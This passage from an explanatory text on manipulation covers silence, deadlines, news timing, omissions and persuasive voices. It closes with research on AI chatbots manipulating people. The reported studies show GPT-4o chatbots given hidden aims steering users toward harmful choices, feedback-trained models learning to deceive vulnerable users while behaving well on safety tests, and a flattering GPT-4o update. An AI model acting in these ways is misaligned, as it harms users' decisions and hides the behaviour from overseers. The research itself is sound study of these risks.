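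### Long silences in negotiation

Many people think of a longer silence as a weapon. Rappaport quotes the psychologist Thomas Hills on a scene from the *Godfather* films. A landlord who had refused to let an evicted woman return tells the young Vito Corleone that he has changed his mind. Vito says nothing, and the landlord offers to keep her rent the same. When Vito still says nothing, the landlord lowers it.

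*Silence is golden* (Curhan, Overbeck and colleagues, 2022) tested two explanations of how silence affects a negotiation. Silence might intimidate the other side into making concessions, or it might give negotiators time to think. To tell these apart, the researchers distinguished claiming value from creating it.

Suppose a job candidate and a recruiter are negotiating a salary and a start date. The candidate gains 60 points if she gets her way on salary and 20 if she gets her way on the date. The recruiter gains 20 from salary and 60 from the date. If they split both issues evenly, each gets 30 + 10 = 40 points, for a total of 80. If she gets her way on salary and he gets his on the date, each gets 60, for a total of 120, so the trade creates 40 points of value. Claiming value means getting a larger share of the total, whatever its size. Negotiators often miss such trades because they assume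 that one side can gain only what the other loses, which is called fixed-pie thinking.

Curhan and colleagues had pairs of people negotiate a pay package in the laboratory and used an algorithm to find every silence of at least three seconds. Walsh recounts in *In negotiation, use silence to improve outcomes for all* that breakthroughs were more likely after one of these silences than at any other point. That doesn't prove that silence helped, since people may go quiet because they are already having an idea. In later experiments, the researchers therefore told one or both negotiators to use silence. This led pairs to create more value, and worked better than telling them to solve problems together. Long silences had no detectable link with the share of value a negotiator claimed or with how the other side felt afterwards.

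Silence didn't help everyone. When the researchers drew attention to differences in status, candidates who went silent in front of a higher-status recruiter gained nothing, and Walsh reports that they felt worse about the process. Curhan suggests that they spent the silence dwelling on how tense it was.

The result on claiming value may also be less settled than it looks. *The Benefits of Silence in Negotiation*, an earlier conference paper by three of the same researchers (Cho, Zhang and Overbeck, 2015), reported that brief silences helped people claim value as well as create it.

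These experiments are evidence against the idea that silence is intimidating in itself, but it could still intimidate Vito's landlord, who has just learned that Vito is powerful and is left to imagine what he might do next. Laboratory volunteers have nothing comparable to fear. Curhan and colleagues also didn't study what negotiators said or did just before they went quiet, and a glare would presumably make a difference.

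### The gap before an answer

In everyday conversation, people usually reply within half a second. Tanya Stivers and colleagues (2009) found that, across ten languages, answers confirming what the questioner had asked tended to come faster than answers denying it. Kobin Kendrick and Francisco Torreira (2015) found that refusals and disagreements made up a larger share of replies after gaps of more than about 700 milliseconds. A listener who notices a delay therefore has some reason to expect a no.

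Experimenters can test how listeners react to silence by editing recordings so that only the gap before a reply changes. Roberts, Margutti and Takano put gaps of 0, 600 or 1,200 milliseconds before replies in staged telephone calls (*Judgments concerning the valence of inter-turn silence across speakers of American English*, 2011). American, Italian and Japanese listeners all gave lower ratings to replies that followed longer gaps. Average ratings also differed between the three groups, which the researchers attributed to different expectations about how readily people agree.

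A speaker's accent can also affect how listeners interpret a pause. In 2023 Matzinger and colleagues played 100 Polish speakers short exchanges with a gap of either 200 or 1,200 milliseconds before the reply. After the longer gap, people answering trivia questions seemed less knowledgeable and less confident. Native speakers agreeing to a request also seemed less willing after the longer gap, but speakers with a Chinese accent did not, probably because listeners assumed that it takes time to put together a sentence in a foreign language. Listeners made no such allowance when they judged knowledge and confidence, and a foreign accent lowered those ratings about five times as much as a long gap did. *A Cross-Cultural Approach to Cognitive State Attribution based on Inter-turn Speech Pauses* repeated the experiment with speakers of Chinese and found the same pattern.

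Longer delays before answering can make people seem dishonest. *Slow Lies* (Ziano and Wang, 2020) reports 14 experiments with 7,565 participants. In one, people heard recordings of someone denying a theft or claiming to have liked a friend's cake. On a seven-point scale, they rated the answer 0.41 points less sincere after a two-second delay than after none, and 0.83 points less sincere after five seconds. Ratings were hardly lower after ten seconds than after five. In another, participants watched a suspect in a police interview deny stealing from an employer. They judged the suspect guilty 40 per cent of the time when the denial was immediate, and 73 per cent of the time when it came after five seconds.

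Listeners interpret a silence by guessing what the speaker was doing during it. Ziano and Wang found that people suspect a slow speaker of suppressing the truth or making something up, unless there is a better explanation. When a man took ten seconds to deny having stolen some candy earlier that day, he seemed 1.6 points less sincere than if he had answered at once. When the alleged theft was ten years old, the difference shrank to about 0.5 points and was no longer statistically significant, presumably because he might have been trying to remember. People did not excuse the same delay when the man was accused of a ten-year-old murder.

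The same few seconds of silence can seem like thought after a difficult question, reluctance after a request and evasion after an accusation. This may be why long silences did so little harm in Curhan's negotiations, where the other side had just made an offer worth thinking about. *When Silence Speaks* (Wan and Chambers, 2026) found that longer gaps made answers to socially awkward questions seem less sincere to all listeners. Compared with young native speakers, non-native speakers were more tolerant of these gaps and older native speakers were less tolerant.

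Silence and timing may matter less in real conversations. In three experiments reported in *Don't hesitate! The length of inter-turn gaps influences observers' interactional attributions*, Henetz (2017) lengthened the gaps in recorded exchanges, which changed how observers rated qualities such as attentiveness and awkwardness. None of the effects replicated when people heard the same questions and answers within the original conversation. Someone who hears only a question, a gap and a "No, I didn't" has little else to judge the speaker by.

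People tend to take longer to lie than to tell the truth, but a delay is a poor basis for judging one person. Ziano and Wang found that telling people to ignore the speed of an answer reduced its influence, which might help an innocent suspect who is slow to reply. The instruction would help less against a practised liar. A dishonest boiler seller who has heard the question about the neighbours fifty times will have a quick answer ready, while an honest new recruit may have to stop and think.

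### Refusing to speak

A politician can stay silent on one matter while talking about others. In a 1980 paper, the communication scholar Barry Brummett analysed such refusals to speak as a political strategy. According to Rappaport's summary, Brummett considers a silence strategic if it violates expectations, if the public gives it fairly predictable meanings, and if it seems intentional and directed at an audience. One of Brummett's examples was President Carter, who cancelled a televised speech on energy in July 1979 without explaining why and spent about ten days at Camp David while the country speculated.

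People notice a silence only when they expect the speaker to comment, as they would expect a transport minister to comment on a train crash. Brummett's criteria concern how a silence looks from outside, so a minister who said nothing because she was ill or undecided might meet all of them without having any strategy.

Even a deliberate silence may be innocent. Rappaport's examples include Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who chose not to write a separate opinion in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 case in which the US Supreme Court recognised a right to same-sex marriage. She later explained that a single opinion was more powerful and clearer for those who had to live by it. Her silence hid some disagreement about the legal reasoning, but few people would call it manipulative, just as few would call a doctor manipulative for refusing to discuss a patient.

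### Deadlines

A deadline means people can lose an offer by waiting, and it leaves them less time to find out whether the offer is any good. Both effects help the boiler seller. If the price lasts only "until I leave", the parents can't ring the neighbours before they decide.

Even a deadline that makes no practical difference can draw people towards a worse option. Meng Zhu, Yang Yang and Christopher Hsee (2018) let participants choose between tasks with different pay. More people chose the lower-paid task when it had a shorter deadline, although everyone had ample time for either.

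Haste can also make people easier to fool. Bence Bago, David Rand and Gordon Pennycook (2020) asked people to judge news headlines quickly while holding a pattern in memory, and then gave them time to reconsider. Reconsidering reduced their belief in false headlines but not in true ones. The memory task makes it hard to say how much of this was due to time pressure alone. The US Federal Trade Commission lists pressure to act immediately among its main signs of a scam.

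Many deadlines are real, but some are false. Arunesh Mathur and colleagues (2019) examined about 11,000 shopping websites and found countdown timers on 361 of them. On 140 of those sites, at least one timer was false because it restarted or because the offer continued after time ran out. False timers look the same as real ones in a screenshot, so the researchers had to check what happened when a page reloaded or a timer reached zero.

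### Choosing a busy day

People can also time an announcement so that few others notice it. On the afternoon of 11 September 2001, the British government adviser Jo Moore wrote in a memo that it was "a very good day to get out anything we want to bury". The memo leaked, and Zhuravskaya (2017) cites it in *Independent Media and Contemporary Military Doctrines*. Outsiders rarely get such direct evidence of intent, so they usually have to look for patterns across many days.

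Durante and Zhuravskaya (2018), in *Attack When the World Is Not Watching?*, studied the timing of Israeli military operations in Gaza and the West Bank between 2001 and 2011. They listed predictable American events that dominated the news, such as elections, presidential inaugurations and major sports fixtures. Israel carried out attacks on 53.2 per cent of the days just before these events, compared with 38.7 per cent of other days.

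A difference of 14.5 percentage points might have some other cause, so it matters which attacks followed the pattern. Operations with heavy weapons, which are more likely to kill civilians, followed it, but targeted killings, which the Israeli military considers extremely urgent, did not. Attacks also did not cluster around big news that nobody could have foreseen. These findings are hard to explain unless planners were trying to avoid coverage. Zhuravskaya also explains why planners would care about the day after an attack. American reports on that day were more likely to include interviews with victims' relatives and footage of funerals. She and Durante found no such timing in Palestinian attacks.

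American presidents seem to time executive orders in a similar way. In *Media Attention and Strategic Timing in Politics*, Djourelova and Durante (2021) studied four decades of these orders, which presidents can issue without a vote in Congress. Presidents were more likely to sign one on the eve of a day when other stories dominated the news, but only under divided government, when Congress is more likely to criticise them. The orders most likely to attract bad publicity accounted for this pattern. As in the Israeli case, the timing followed predictable news rather than surprises.

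These two studies are good evidence that people choose busy days on purpose, but weaker evidence that it works, because the researchers didn't test whether the public ended up with a better opinion of those responsible. Crowded news does seem to affect what officials do, even when nobody has planned the timing. Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg (2007) looked at about 5,000 natural disasters and found that the US government was less likely to send relief when a disaster coincided with something like the Olympic Games, apparently because the disaster got less coverage.

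Whether burying news on a busy day is manipulative depends on the definition of manipulation. The announcement may be entirely true and available to anyone who looks for it. But the timing exploits the public's limited attention and works best if nobody notices it, which comes close to the hidden influence that Susser and colleagues describe. A detector that reads only the announcement can't identify this tactic, because the text would be the same on a quiet day. Even if the detector also checks what else was in the news, one coincidence is weak evidence, because some announcements fall on busy days by chance.

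### Leaving things out

Omissions are harder to find than buried news, which has at least been published, but a few leave a trace in the wording. Wang and Ziano (2023), in *Give Me a Straight Answer*, discuss a reply much like one that President Clinton gave in 1998. Asked if it is true that he had no sexual relationship with a woman, a man answers, "There is not a sexual relationship." This could be literally true if the relationship is over. A careful annotator who compared the answer with the question could mark the word "is".

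Silence can mislead people even when they could, in principle, protect themselves by being suspicious of it. Suppose each seller has a product of quality 1 to 5, and can either prove its quality or say nothing, but can't lie. Sellers with a 5 will prove it, so buyers should conclude that a silent seller has a 4 at best. That gives sellers with a 4 a reason to speak up. The same reasoning applies to 3 and then to 2, until only sellers with a 1 have nothing to gain by speaking. When Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (2021) had people play a similar game in a laboratory, the players followed this reasoning only partway. Those with low numbers often stayed silent, and the players who had to guess those numbers guessed too high.

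Software that marks spans of text is little help in finding omissions, because most leave nothing to mark. The driving-charge leaflet, for example, may have left out the exemption for residents. Or suppose the boiler plan excludes boilers more than ten years old, and the family's boiler is twelve. The seller says, truthfully, "The plan covers this model." To find the omission, a person or program would need to know the plan's terms and the boiler's age, and have some way to tell which missing facts matter.

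A program could compare the pitch with the contract, or with a list of facts that the law requires sellers to disclose. It would catch the ten-year limit if the contract mentioned it, but it couldn't tell that this family's boiler was too old unless someone gave it the boiler's age.

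## How does the sound of a voice persuade?

"The plan covers this model" can sound like a fact or a guess, depending on how loudly and quickly the boiler seller says it and whether his voice drops at the end or rises as if he were asking a question. A transcript doesn't record these differences, but software can measure them in a recording.

### Measuring a voice

Researchers often take these measurements with a speech-analysis program called Praat.

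| Feature | What listeners hear | What the software measures |
|---|---|---|
| Loudness | A strong or a soft voice | Average sound level in decibels, ignoring silences |
| Pitch | A high or a low voice | How many times per second the vocal folds vibrate |
| Pitch movement | A lively or a flat voice, or a rise or fall at the end of a sentence | The spread of the pitch values, or how fast pitch is changing in the last few hundredths of a second |
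| Pace | Fast or slow speech | Syllables per second of speaking time |
| Voice quality | A breathy, creaky or tense voice | Irregularities between one vibration and the next, and the amount of high-frequency energy |

Measurements of loudness and pitch can be misleading. A speaker who leans towards the microphone seems louder without raising their voice. Pitch trackers sometimes mistake a voice for one an octave higher or lower, so researchers set the range the software searches, and their choice can affect the results. Researchers also convert pitch from hertz (vibrations per second) to semitones, because people hear pitch in ratios. The distance from a pitch of f₁ hertz to one of f₂ hertz is 12 × log₂(f₂/f₁) semitones, so rises from 100 to 200 hertz and from 200 to 400 hertz are both 12 semitones.

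### Four experiments on persuasive voices

*How the Voice Persuades* (Van Zant and Berger, 2019) examines what ordinary people do with their voices when they want to persuade someone, and whether it works. Many earlier studies couldn't show this because researchers changed one vocal feature at a time, by instructing an actor or editing a recording. Van Zant and Berger let the speakers decide how to change their voices. In the first experiment, 24 people in soundproof rooms each recorded the same positive review of a television twice, once as they would normally read it and once in a way that might persuade a listener to buy. They had to keep to the script, and persuading a listener gave them a chance to win a $50 gift card. Another 713 people, recruited online, each heard one recording and rated how much they would like to buy the television and how satisfied they expected to be with it.

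The second experiment was similar, and its 49 speakers included the 24 from the first. In the third, 45 speakers tried to guess people's emotions from their faces or posture, then wrote and recorded their own reviews of the faces task. The researchers told some of them to make the wording persuasive as well. In the fourth, listeners chose which of the two tasks to do themselves after hearing one of two speakers, a man or a woman. The researchers had picked these two from 44 new speakers because their loudness changed by a typical amount and their other features changed little.

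| Experiment | Listeners | Outcome | Normal voice | Persuasive voice | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 713 | Attitude to the television (1 to 7) | 5.01 | 5.17 | 0.15 standard deviations |
| 2 | 1,104 | Attitude to the television (1 to 7) | 4.78 | 4.98 | 0.18 standard deviations |
| 3 | 1,086 | Attitude to the task (1 to 7) | 4.51 | 4.86 | 0.28 standard deviations |
| 4 | 1,313 | Chose the recommended task | 76% | 81% | Odds 1.4 times higher |

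These effects are small. In the fourth experiment, the persuasive voice won over about one extra listener in twenty, and Van Zant and Berger acknowledge that they may have picked two unusually effective speakers. But persuasive wording had no detectable effect on listeners' attitudes in the third experiment.

### Unnoticed or confident?

People often resist a message when they can tell that someone is trying to persuade them. A persuasive voice might avoid this resistance because listeners don't notice the attempt, which Van Zant and Berger call the detectability account. Under their alternative, the confidence account, listeners may well notice the attempt but find it persuasive anyway because the speaker sounds sure.

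If the detectability account is right, a persuasive voice should be much less effective once listeners know the speaker is trying to persuade them. To test this, half of the listeners in the first experiment read a notice saying that the manufacturer had paid for the review. The notice made them like the television less (5.00 against 5.18), but the persuasive voice helped about as much with the notice as without it. In the second experiment, some speakers said, "I would like to convince you to purchase this Smart TV." This put listeners off more (4.70 against 5.08), but again there was no sign that it weakened the effect of the voice.

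These two results are weak evidence against the detectability account. The effect of the voice in the first experiment was so small (p = 0.049) that the researchers could easily have failed to notice if the disclosure had halved it. The third experiment is more convincing because the researchers asked listeners whether the speaker was obviously trying to persuade them. Listeners who heard the persuasive voice were more likely to think so (4.56 against 4.18 on a seven-point scale), yet they also liked the task more. The same was true in the fourth experiment.

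The results fit the confidence account better. In every experiment the persuasive voice made speakers sound more confident, by 0.19 to 0.49 standard deviations. When the researchers adjusted for perceived confidence, most of the voice's effect on attitudes and choices disappeared. Speakers in the last two experiments also reported trying to sound confident. Listeners in the fourth apparently took the confidence to mean that the speaker really liked the task, and they rated the persuasive voice as more sincere (5.61 against 5.10). This evidence isn't conclusive, because the researchers measured how confident each speaker seemed but didn't control it. A listener who already liked the idea of the television might have judged its reviewer to be more confident as a result.

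### Which features mattered

Speakers raised their voices, varied their loudness more and spoke at a higher pitch when they tried to persuade. Those in the fourth experiment wore clip-on microphones, so leaning forward couldn't have affected the measurements. On average they became 1 decibel louder, and their pitch rose by 0.9 semitones, from roughly 125 to 131 hertz. Speakers also talked faster in the first three experiments, but not in the fourth. They didn't consistently change how often they paused or whether their pitch rose or fell at the end.

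Only loudness and its variation predicted listeners' attitudes. Higher pitch, more varied pitch and faster speech had no detectable effect. But the two loudness measures explain little of the persuasive voice's effect. Across the first three experiments, its standardised effect on attitudes was 0.10 before the researchers allowed for these measures and 0.09 afterwards. Listeners must have been responding mainly to something else, which may have been voice quality or which words the speaker stressed. Averages over a whole recording would miss that stress.

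### Falling intonation

A fall in pitch at the end of a sentence makes it sound like a statement, and a rise makes it sound like a question. Vaughan-Johnston et al. (2024) tested how this affects persuasion in three experiments with 277, 321 and 447 people. They edited recorded messages to raise or lower the pitch of the last word in some sentences and changed nothing else. Falling intonation made speakers sound more confident, but in the first two experiments it did not make the messages more persuasive overall.

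The effect of falling intonation depended on the quality of the arguments. In the second experiment, Canadian students heard a proposal for students to work for their university in return for help with tuition fees. Falling intonation improved attitudes to the proposal by 0.38 points when the arguments were strong, and worsened them by 0.47 points when they were weak. Vaughan-Johnston et al. think that people listen more carefully to a speaker who seems knowledgeable, and so notice how good or bad her arguments are. Consistent with this, about three-quarters of the thoughts listeners wrote down after falling intonation were relevant to the message, compared with two-thirds after rising intonation.

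The finding is still tentative. In the other two experiments, falling intonation did not significantly harm weak arguments. In the third, the expected pattern appeared when the researchers edited 75 per cent of the sentences, but not when they edited 25 per cent. The pattern did not appear in an unpublished study either, but it remained when the researchers pooled all four studies.

### Fast and slow speech

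Psychologists often explain such results with the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s. In this model, people who are able and willing to think about a message weigh its arguments, while people who are distracted or uninterested rely on cues, such as whether the speaker sounds sure. Many listeners are somewhere in between, and the speaker's voice can affect how hard they think.

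*Paralinguistic Features Communicated through Voice can Affect Appraisals of Confidence* (Guyer, Briñol and colleagues, 2021) reviews evidence that a confident voice can persuade people whether or not they are thinking carefully about the message. In one experiment, researchers raised or lowered the pitch of a recorded speaker's voice and distracted some listeners by having them memorise an eight-digit number. The lower voice sounded more confident and was more persuasive. It persuaded distracted listeners without making their thoughts about the proposal more favourable. Attentive listeners did think more favourably of the proposal when the voice was low, so paying attention didn't protect them from its influence.

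This model can account for a confident voice helping, having no effect or backfiring. The best tests of it are therefore those in which researchers decide beforehand how much listeners can think, as they did with the eight-digit number.

The two routes help explain the mixed findings on pace. Faster speakers generally sound more confident, which helps them with listeners who rely on cues. Speaking quickly can also help with attentive listeners. Amitava Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2003) found that people who listened carefully to an advertisement for a health supplement had more favourable thoughts about it when the announcer spoke quickly. But listeners can't weigh arguments delivered too fast. According to Guyer and colleagues, very rapid speech makes strong arguments less persuasive and weak ones more persuasive. The boiler seller might therefore benefit from rushing through the plan's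 exclusions, while the engineer warning villagers about the dam would want them to follow every word.

Slower speech has advantages in conversation. Giovanni Luca Cascio Rizzo and Jonah Berger analysed hundreds of customer-service calls and ran five experiments. Knowledge at Wharton, the magazine of Berger's business school, reports that slowing from 5.22 to 4.63 syllables per second, about 11 per cent, went with a 7.1 per cent increase in customer satisfaction. Slower speakers seemed more empathetic, apparently because they sounded as if they were thinking about the other person. The researchers don't recommend speaking extremely slowly, because it might convey hesitation.

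These findings are compatible with the benefits of fast speech because people use pace to judge different things. Someone hearing an advertisement may wonder whether the announcer believes in the product, while a customer with a complaint wants to know whether anyone is paying attention. Being satisfied with a call is also different from accepting a claim. When a caller has to seem both competent and considerate, a moderate pace may work best. Scientific American describes a study of 100 interviewers who phoned people to ask them to take a survey. Those who spoke at about 3.5 words per second had more success than faster or slower callers, and varying their pitch made no difference.

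### When a confident tone is manipulative

People who know what they are talking about tend to sound surer, so it is reasonable to give some weight to a confident voice. When Susan Brennan and Maurice Williams (1995) asked people trivia questions, those who gave wrong answers used rising intonation twice as often as falling. A manipulator can exploit this by sounding surer than he is. On Noggle's trickery account, the boiler seller manipulates the parents if he uses a firm tone to make them think he is certain when he isn't. If he is certain, the same tone gives them an accurate impression, even if he has rehearsed it.

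Listeners are poor at telling whether a speaker is convinced or only sounds it. Many of the speakers in Van Zant and Berger's first two experiments were reading a script about "my experience using this Smart TV", so they were presumably performing the conviction in their voices, but it still persuaded listeners. Synthetic voices, which a later section discusses, have no conviction behind them.

A confident tone also makes people sound honest. Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021), in *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker*, randomly varied the pitch, loudness and duration of nonsense words and played 880 pairs of them to 20 French speakers. In one session, participants chose which word in each pair sounded more certain, and in another, a week earlier or later, which sounded less honest. A voice seemed both certain and honest if its pitch fell, it was louder at the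 start and the speech was fast. The two sets of judgements matched for 61 per cent of the pairs, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

This overlap makes feigned confidence especially useful to a liar, but suspicion can make it less effective. Goupil and colleagues told some new listeners that the speakers were playing poker and might be bluffing. These listeners interpreted the same sounds in different ways, probably because some took a confident voice as a sign of a bluff.

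One possible defence of the seller is that he has talked himself into believing his own pitch. Shao and Bautista, in *Amplifying Truth?* (2025), tested a simple version of this idea by having 80 students read trivia statements aloud and rate how likely each was to be true. Those who read as loudly as possible did not find the statements significantly more believable than did those who read quietly or normally. The study was small and used trivia, so it can't rule out a larger effect from repeating a sales pitch for months.

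### The sound of a lie

Lies are a good place to look for vocal signs of feigned confidence, if reliable ones exist. Siegfried Sporer and Barbara Schwandt combined the results of 41 studies covering nine features of speech, including pace, pauses and errors. *Markers of Deception in Italian Speech* reports that only two of the nine were reliably linked to lying. Liars spoke at a higher pitch (by 0.268 standard deviations) and took longer to answer (by 0.177).

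A pitch difference of 0.268 standard deviations is little help in detecting lies. Suppose that half of a set of statements are lies, and that the pitches of lies and truths follow bell curves of equal width. The best rule is to call a statement a lie if its pitch is above the midpoint between the two averages. That midpoint is 0.134 standard deviations from each average, so about 55 per cent of each curve is on the correct side of it. A detector that used only pitch would therefore be right about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It would do worse with strangers if it didn't know how high their voices normally were.

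People are poor at detecting lies even when they can both see and hear the speaker. *Deceptively simple*, a paper on what makes people good at lying and at catching liars, cites a meta-analysis of nearly 24,500 judgements in which average accuracy was about 54 per cent. The paper describes individual cues such as pitch as almost useless, because they vary so much between people, and even within one person who is telling the truth.

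The cues also change with the situation. In *Speech timing cues reveal deceptive speech in social deduction board games* (2022), researchers recorded people playing games that required them to lie. Players paused more and for longer when they lied, but their pitch did not measurably change. Sporer and Schwandt found almost the reverse, with lying linked to pitch but not to pauses within speech. Lying in a game may cause little of the stress that raises pitch but still require players to invent things on the spot.

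Better research might find stronger cues to lying. *Indirect and Unconscious Deception Detection* points out that the most cited meta-analysis of these cues relies almost entirely on studies from 1970 to 1997, many of them about feigned emotions. It argues that what people say is more informative than how they sound, at least when they describe events in their own lives.

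## Can AI systems learn to manipulate through words?

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, learns to write by predicting the next word in a huge amount of human text. That text includes sales scripts, propaganda and family quarrels, so a model can easily produce a false deadline or a guilt trip. People who say that AI "can manipulate" usually mean more than this. They may mean that a model manipulates when told to, that training it to please or persuade people makes it manipulative, or that it manipulates people in ordinary use without being asked. These claims need different evidence and suggest different remedies. A company could block customers who write manipulative instructions, but that wouldn't help if the company's own training had made the model manipulative.

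### Following instructions

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot with a hidden aim could talk people into bad decisions. Each of their 233 participants worked through three imaginary problems. Half had to choose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and an online clothes shop. The others had to deal with low self-esteem, a conflict with a friend and criticism at work. Each problem had four options, one of them designed to be the best. The harmful purchases were a suspiciously cheap product that didn't exist, one that was over budget, and one whose subscription made it expensive in the long run. The harmful ways of coping were avoidance, venting and self-blame.

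Participants rated the options, discussed them with a chatbot for at least ten turns, and rated them again. All the chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and had a profile of the participant's personality. The neutral chatbot had instructions to help. The manipulative one earned 100 points if the participant came to favour a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one. A third version had the same points system and a list of 11 strategies, such as flattery, guilt trips and false urgency.

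| Chatbot | Purchases: shifted to a harmful option | Purchases: shifted to the best option | Emotional problems: shifted to a harmful option | Emotional problems: shifted to the best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Manipulative | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Manipulative, with strategies | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

(A change from one harmful option to another counts as a harmful shift.)

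The list of strategies made no detectable difference to people's choices. When the chatbot had the list, it mostly used the pleasant strategies. In conversations about emotional problems, 46 per cent of its replies encouraged people to imagine how good an option would make them feel, and 5 per cent used guilt trips. Most participants found the manipulative chatbots helpful. Among those choosing purchases, 13 per cent of people whose manipulative chatbot didn't have the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 29 per cent of those whose chatbot did. The researchers didn't ask about this directly, so others may have been suspicious without mentioning it.

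These are large effects, but the experiment made manipulation easy. The products had no brand names, so participants couldn't look them up, and nobody stood to lose money. The experiment also didn't include a chatbot that argued openly for a harmful option, so some of the change may have come from ten turns of one-sided advice, which could have worked just as well if the chatbot had admitted its aim.

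A chatbot can also serve a hidden aim without arguing for anything. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built one that worked personalised product advertisements into its answers. Their 179 participants used a chatbot with no advertisements, labelled advertisements or unlabelled ones. People had trouble noticing the advertisements, and they rated answers with unlabelled ones more highly. When the researchers told participants about the advertising, they found it manipulative and intrusive, and trusted the chatbot less.

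Suppose the boiler family asks a chatbot whether a repair plan is worth £90, and the boiler company has paid for a mention in the answer. The answer could be entirely true, but the family would weigh it differently if they knew about the payment. This is close to the hidden influence that Susser and colleagues describe. Users' approval is also a bad guide here, because a company that trained its chatbot on ratings like those in the study would reward it for concealing the advertisements.

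### How training can reward manipulation

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further by rewarding some replies more than others. The reward might depend on paid raters, on users who click a thumbs-up, or on whether a reader bought something. The process goes roughly like this:

1. The model writes several different replies to the same message, which it can do because it picks each word partly at random.
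2. People score the replies, or a second model predicts how people would score them.
3. A training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely.
4. The cycle repeats, often many thousands of times.

This cycle does not record why a reply scored well. Whatever the reader liked about the reply becomes more common, whether that was its accuracy or its flattery.

Training can quickly make a manipulative tactic common, even if the tactic has only a small advantage. Suppose the boiler company's sales software, from the first section, starts with a false deadline in 10 per cent of its messages. Messages with the deadline sell the plan 15 per cent of the time, and the others 10 per cent. In a simplified form of training, each kind of message becomes more common in proportion to its sales rate, so every round multiplies the odds of a false deadline by 0.15/0.10 = 1.5. The odds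 start at 1 to 9, and after n rounds they are 1.5ⁿ/9. False deadlines appear in about 46 per cent of messages after five rounds and 86 per cent after ten. If false deadlines reduced sales, the same process would remove them. Whether training produces manipulation therefore depends largely on whether manipulation is rewarded and whether anyone penalises it.

In an early demonstration, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models to win the approval of simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else.

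This makes sense in terms of rewards. Encouraging a reckless plan may earn a thumbs-up from one user and a thumbs-down from another, and users reveal a lot about themselves in what they write. Training can therefore teach a model to encourage only people who will be grateful for it. Such a model could easily pass an ordinary safety test. If 2 per cent of users are vulnerable, a random sample of 50 would include none of them 36 per cent of the time (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). Williams and Carroll tried further safety training and filtering out bad examples with other models. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes making the manipulation subtler.

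A milder version of the problem soon reached real users. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It withdrew the update within days. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the reward that normally kept flattery in check. Flattery isn't always manipulative, but here the model learned to please people at the expense of their judgement.

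Later that year, Batu El and James Zou trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the sales task, a 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with a 14 per cent increase in deceptive marketing, even though the models had instructions to be truthful.

### Training for political persuasion

Simulated users may be easier to fool than people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 76,977 adults in Britain. The researchers told 19 language models to argue for positions on 707 political issues. Participants gave their opinions on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation. The models were all told to persuade, so the effect of training is the difference between models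 with and without it.

The researchers tried two kinds of training on open models, which anyone can modify. One taught a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, but this had no detectable effect on persuasion. The other used a scoring model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. The chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies at every turn, and participants saw only the one with the highest predicted effect.

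This kind of selection can change what people read without changing the model that writes it. If one reply in ten contained a device that the scorer always preferred, a set of twelve replies would have a 72 per cent chance of including at least one with that device (1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 0.72).

With the scoring model, a small open model shifted opinions by about 9 points, up from about 6, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points on average. The researchers also compared two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained differently, in ways outsiders couldn't see. Changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

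| Comparison | Change in persuasion (points) | Change in share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Open models with the scoring model, against those without | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Open models that imitated persuasive conversations, against those that didn't | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025, against August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |

The reason seems to be that facts, or claims that look like facts, persuade people. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to people's moral values was less effective than the simple instruction. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation and got only 62 per cent of them right, compared with 78 per cent under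 other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that combining the most persuasive features of their experiments would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30 per cent of the claims would be inaccurate.

The false claims don't seem to have persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. Conditions with more false claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers adjusted for the total number of claims. Models that try to produce many facts probably make more false claims because they run out of good ones.

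It is hard to say whether this is manipulation. Rational persuaders also offer facts, and on Noggle's account a sincere mistake isn't manipulative. But a listener can only weigh facts that she has some chance of checking. The most persuasive conditions averaged 22 claims per conversation, which over nine minutes would leave about 25 seconds for each claim, including the time to read and reply. The scoring model fits well with Klenk's idea that manipulators disregard whether their methods reveal reasons to the target, since it ranked replies by their predicted effect on opinion, regardless of whether they were true.

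The results on personal targeting are more reassuring. Giving models details such as participants' age, politics and initial views made them only about 0.4 points more persuasive. However, these details differ from the weaknesses that Williams and Carroll's models learned to exploit, such as a willingness to accept praise for a terrible plan, which is hard to predict from how someone votes.

### Goodbyes on companion apps

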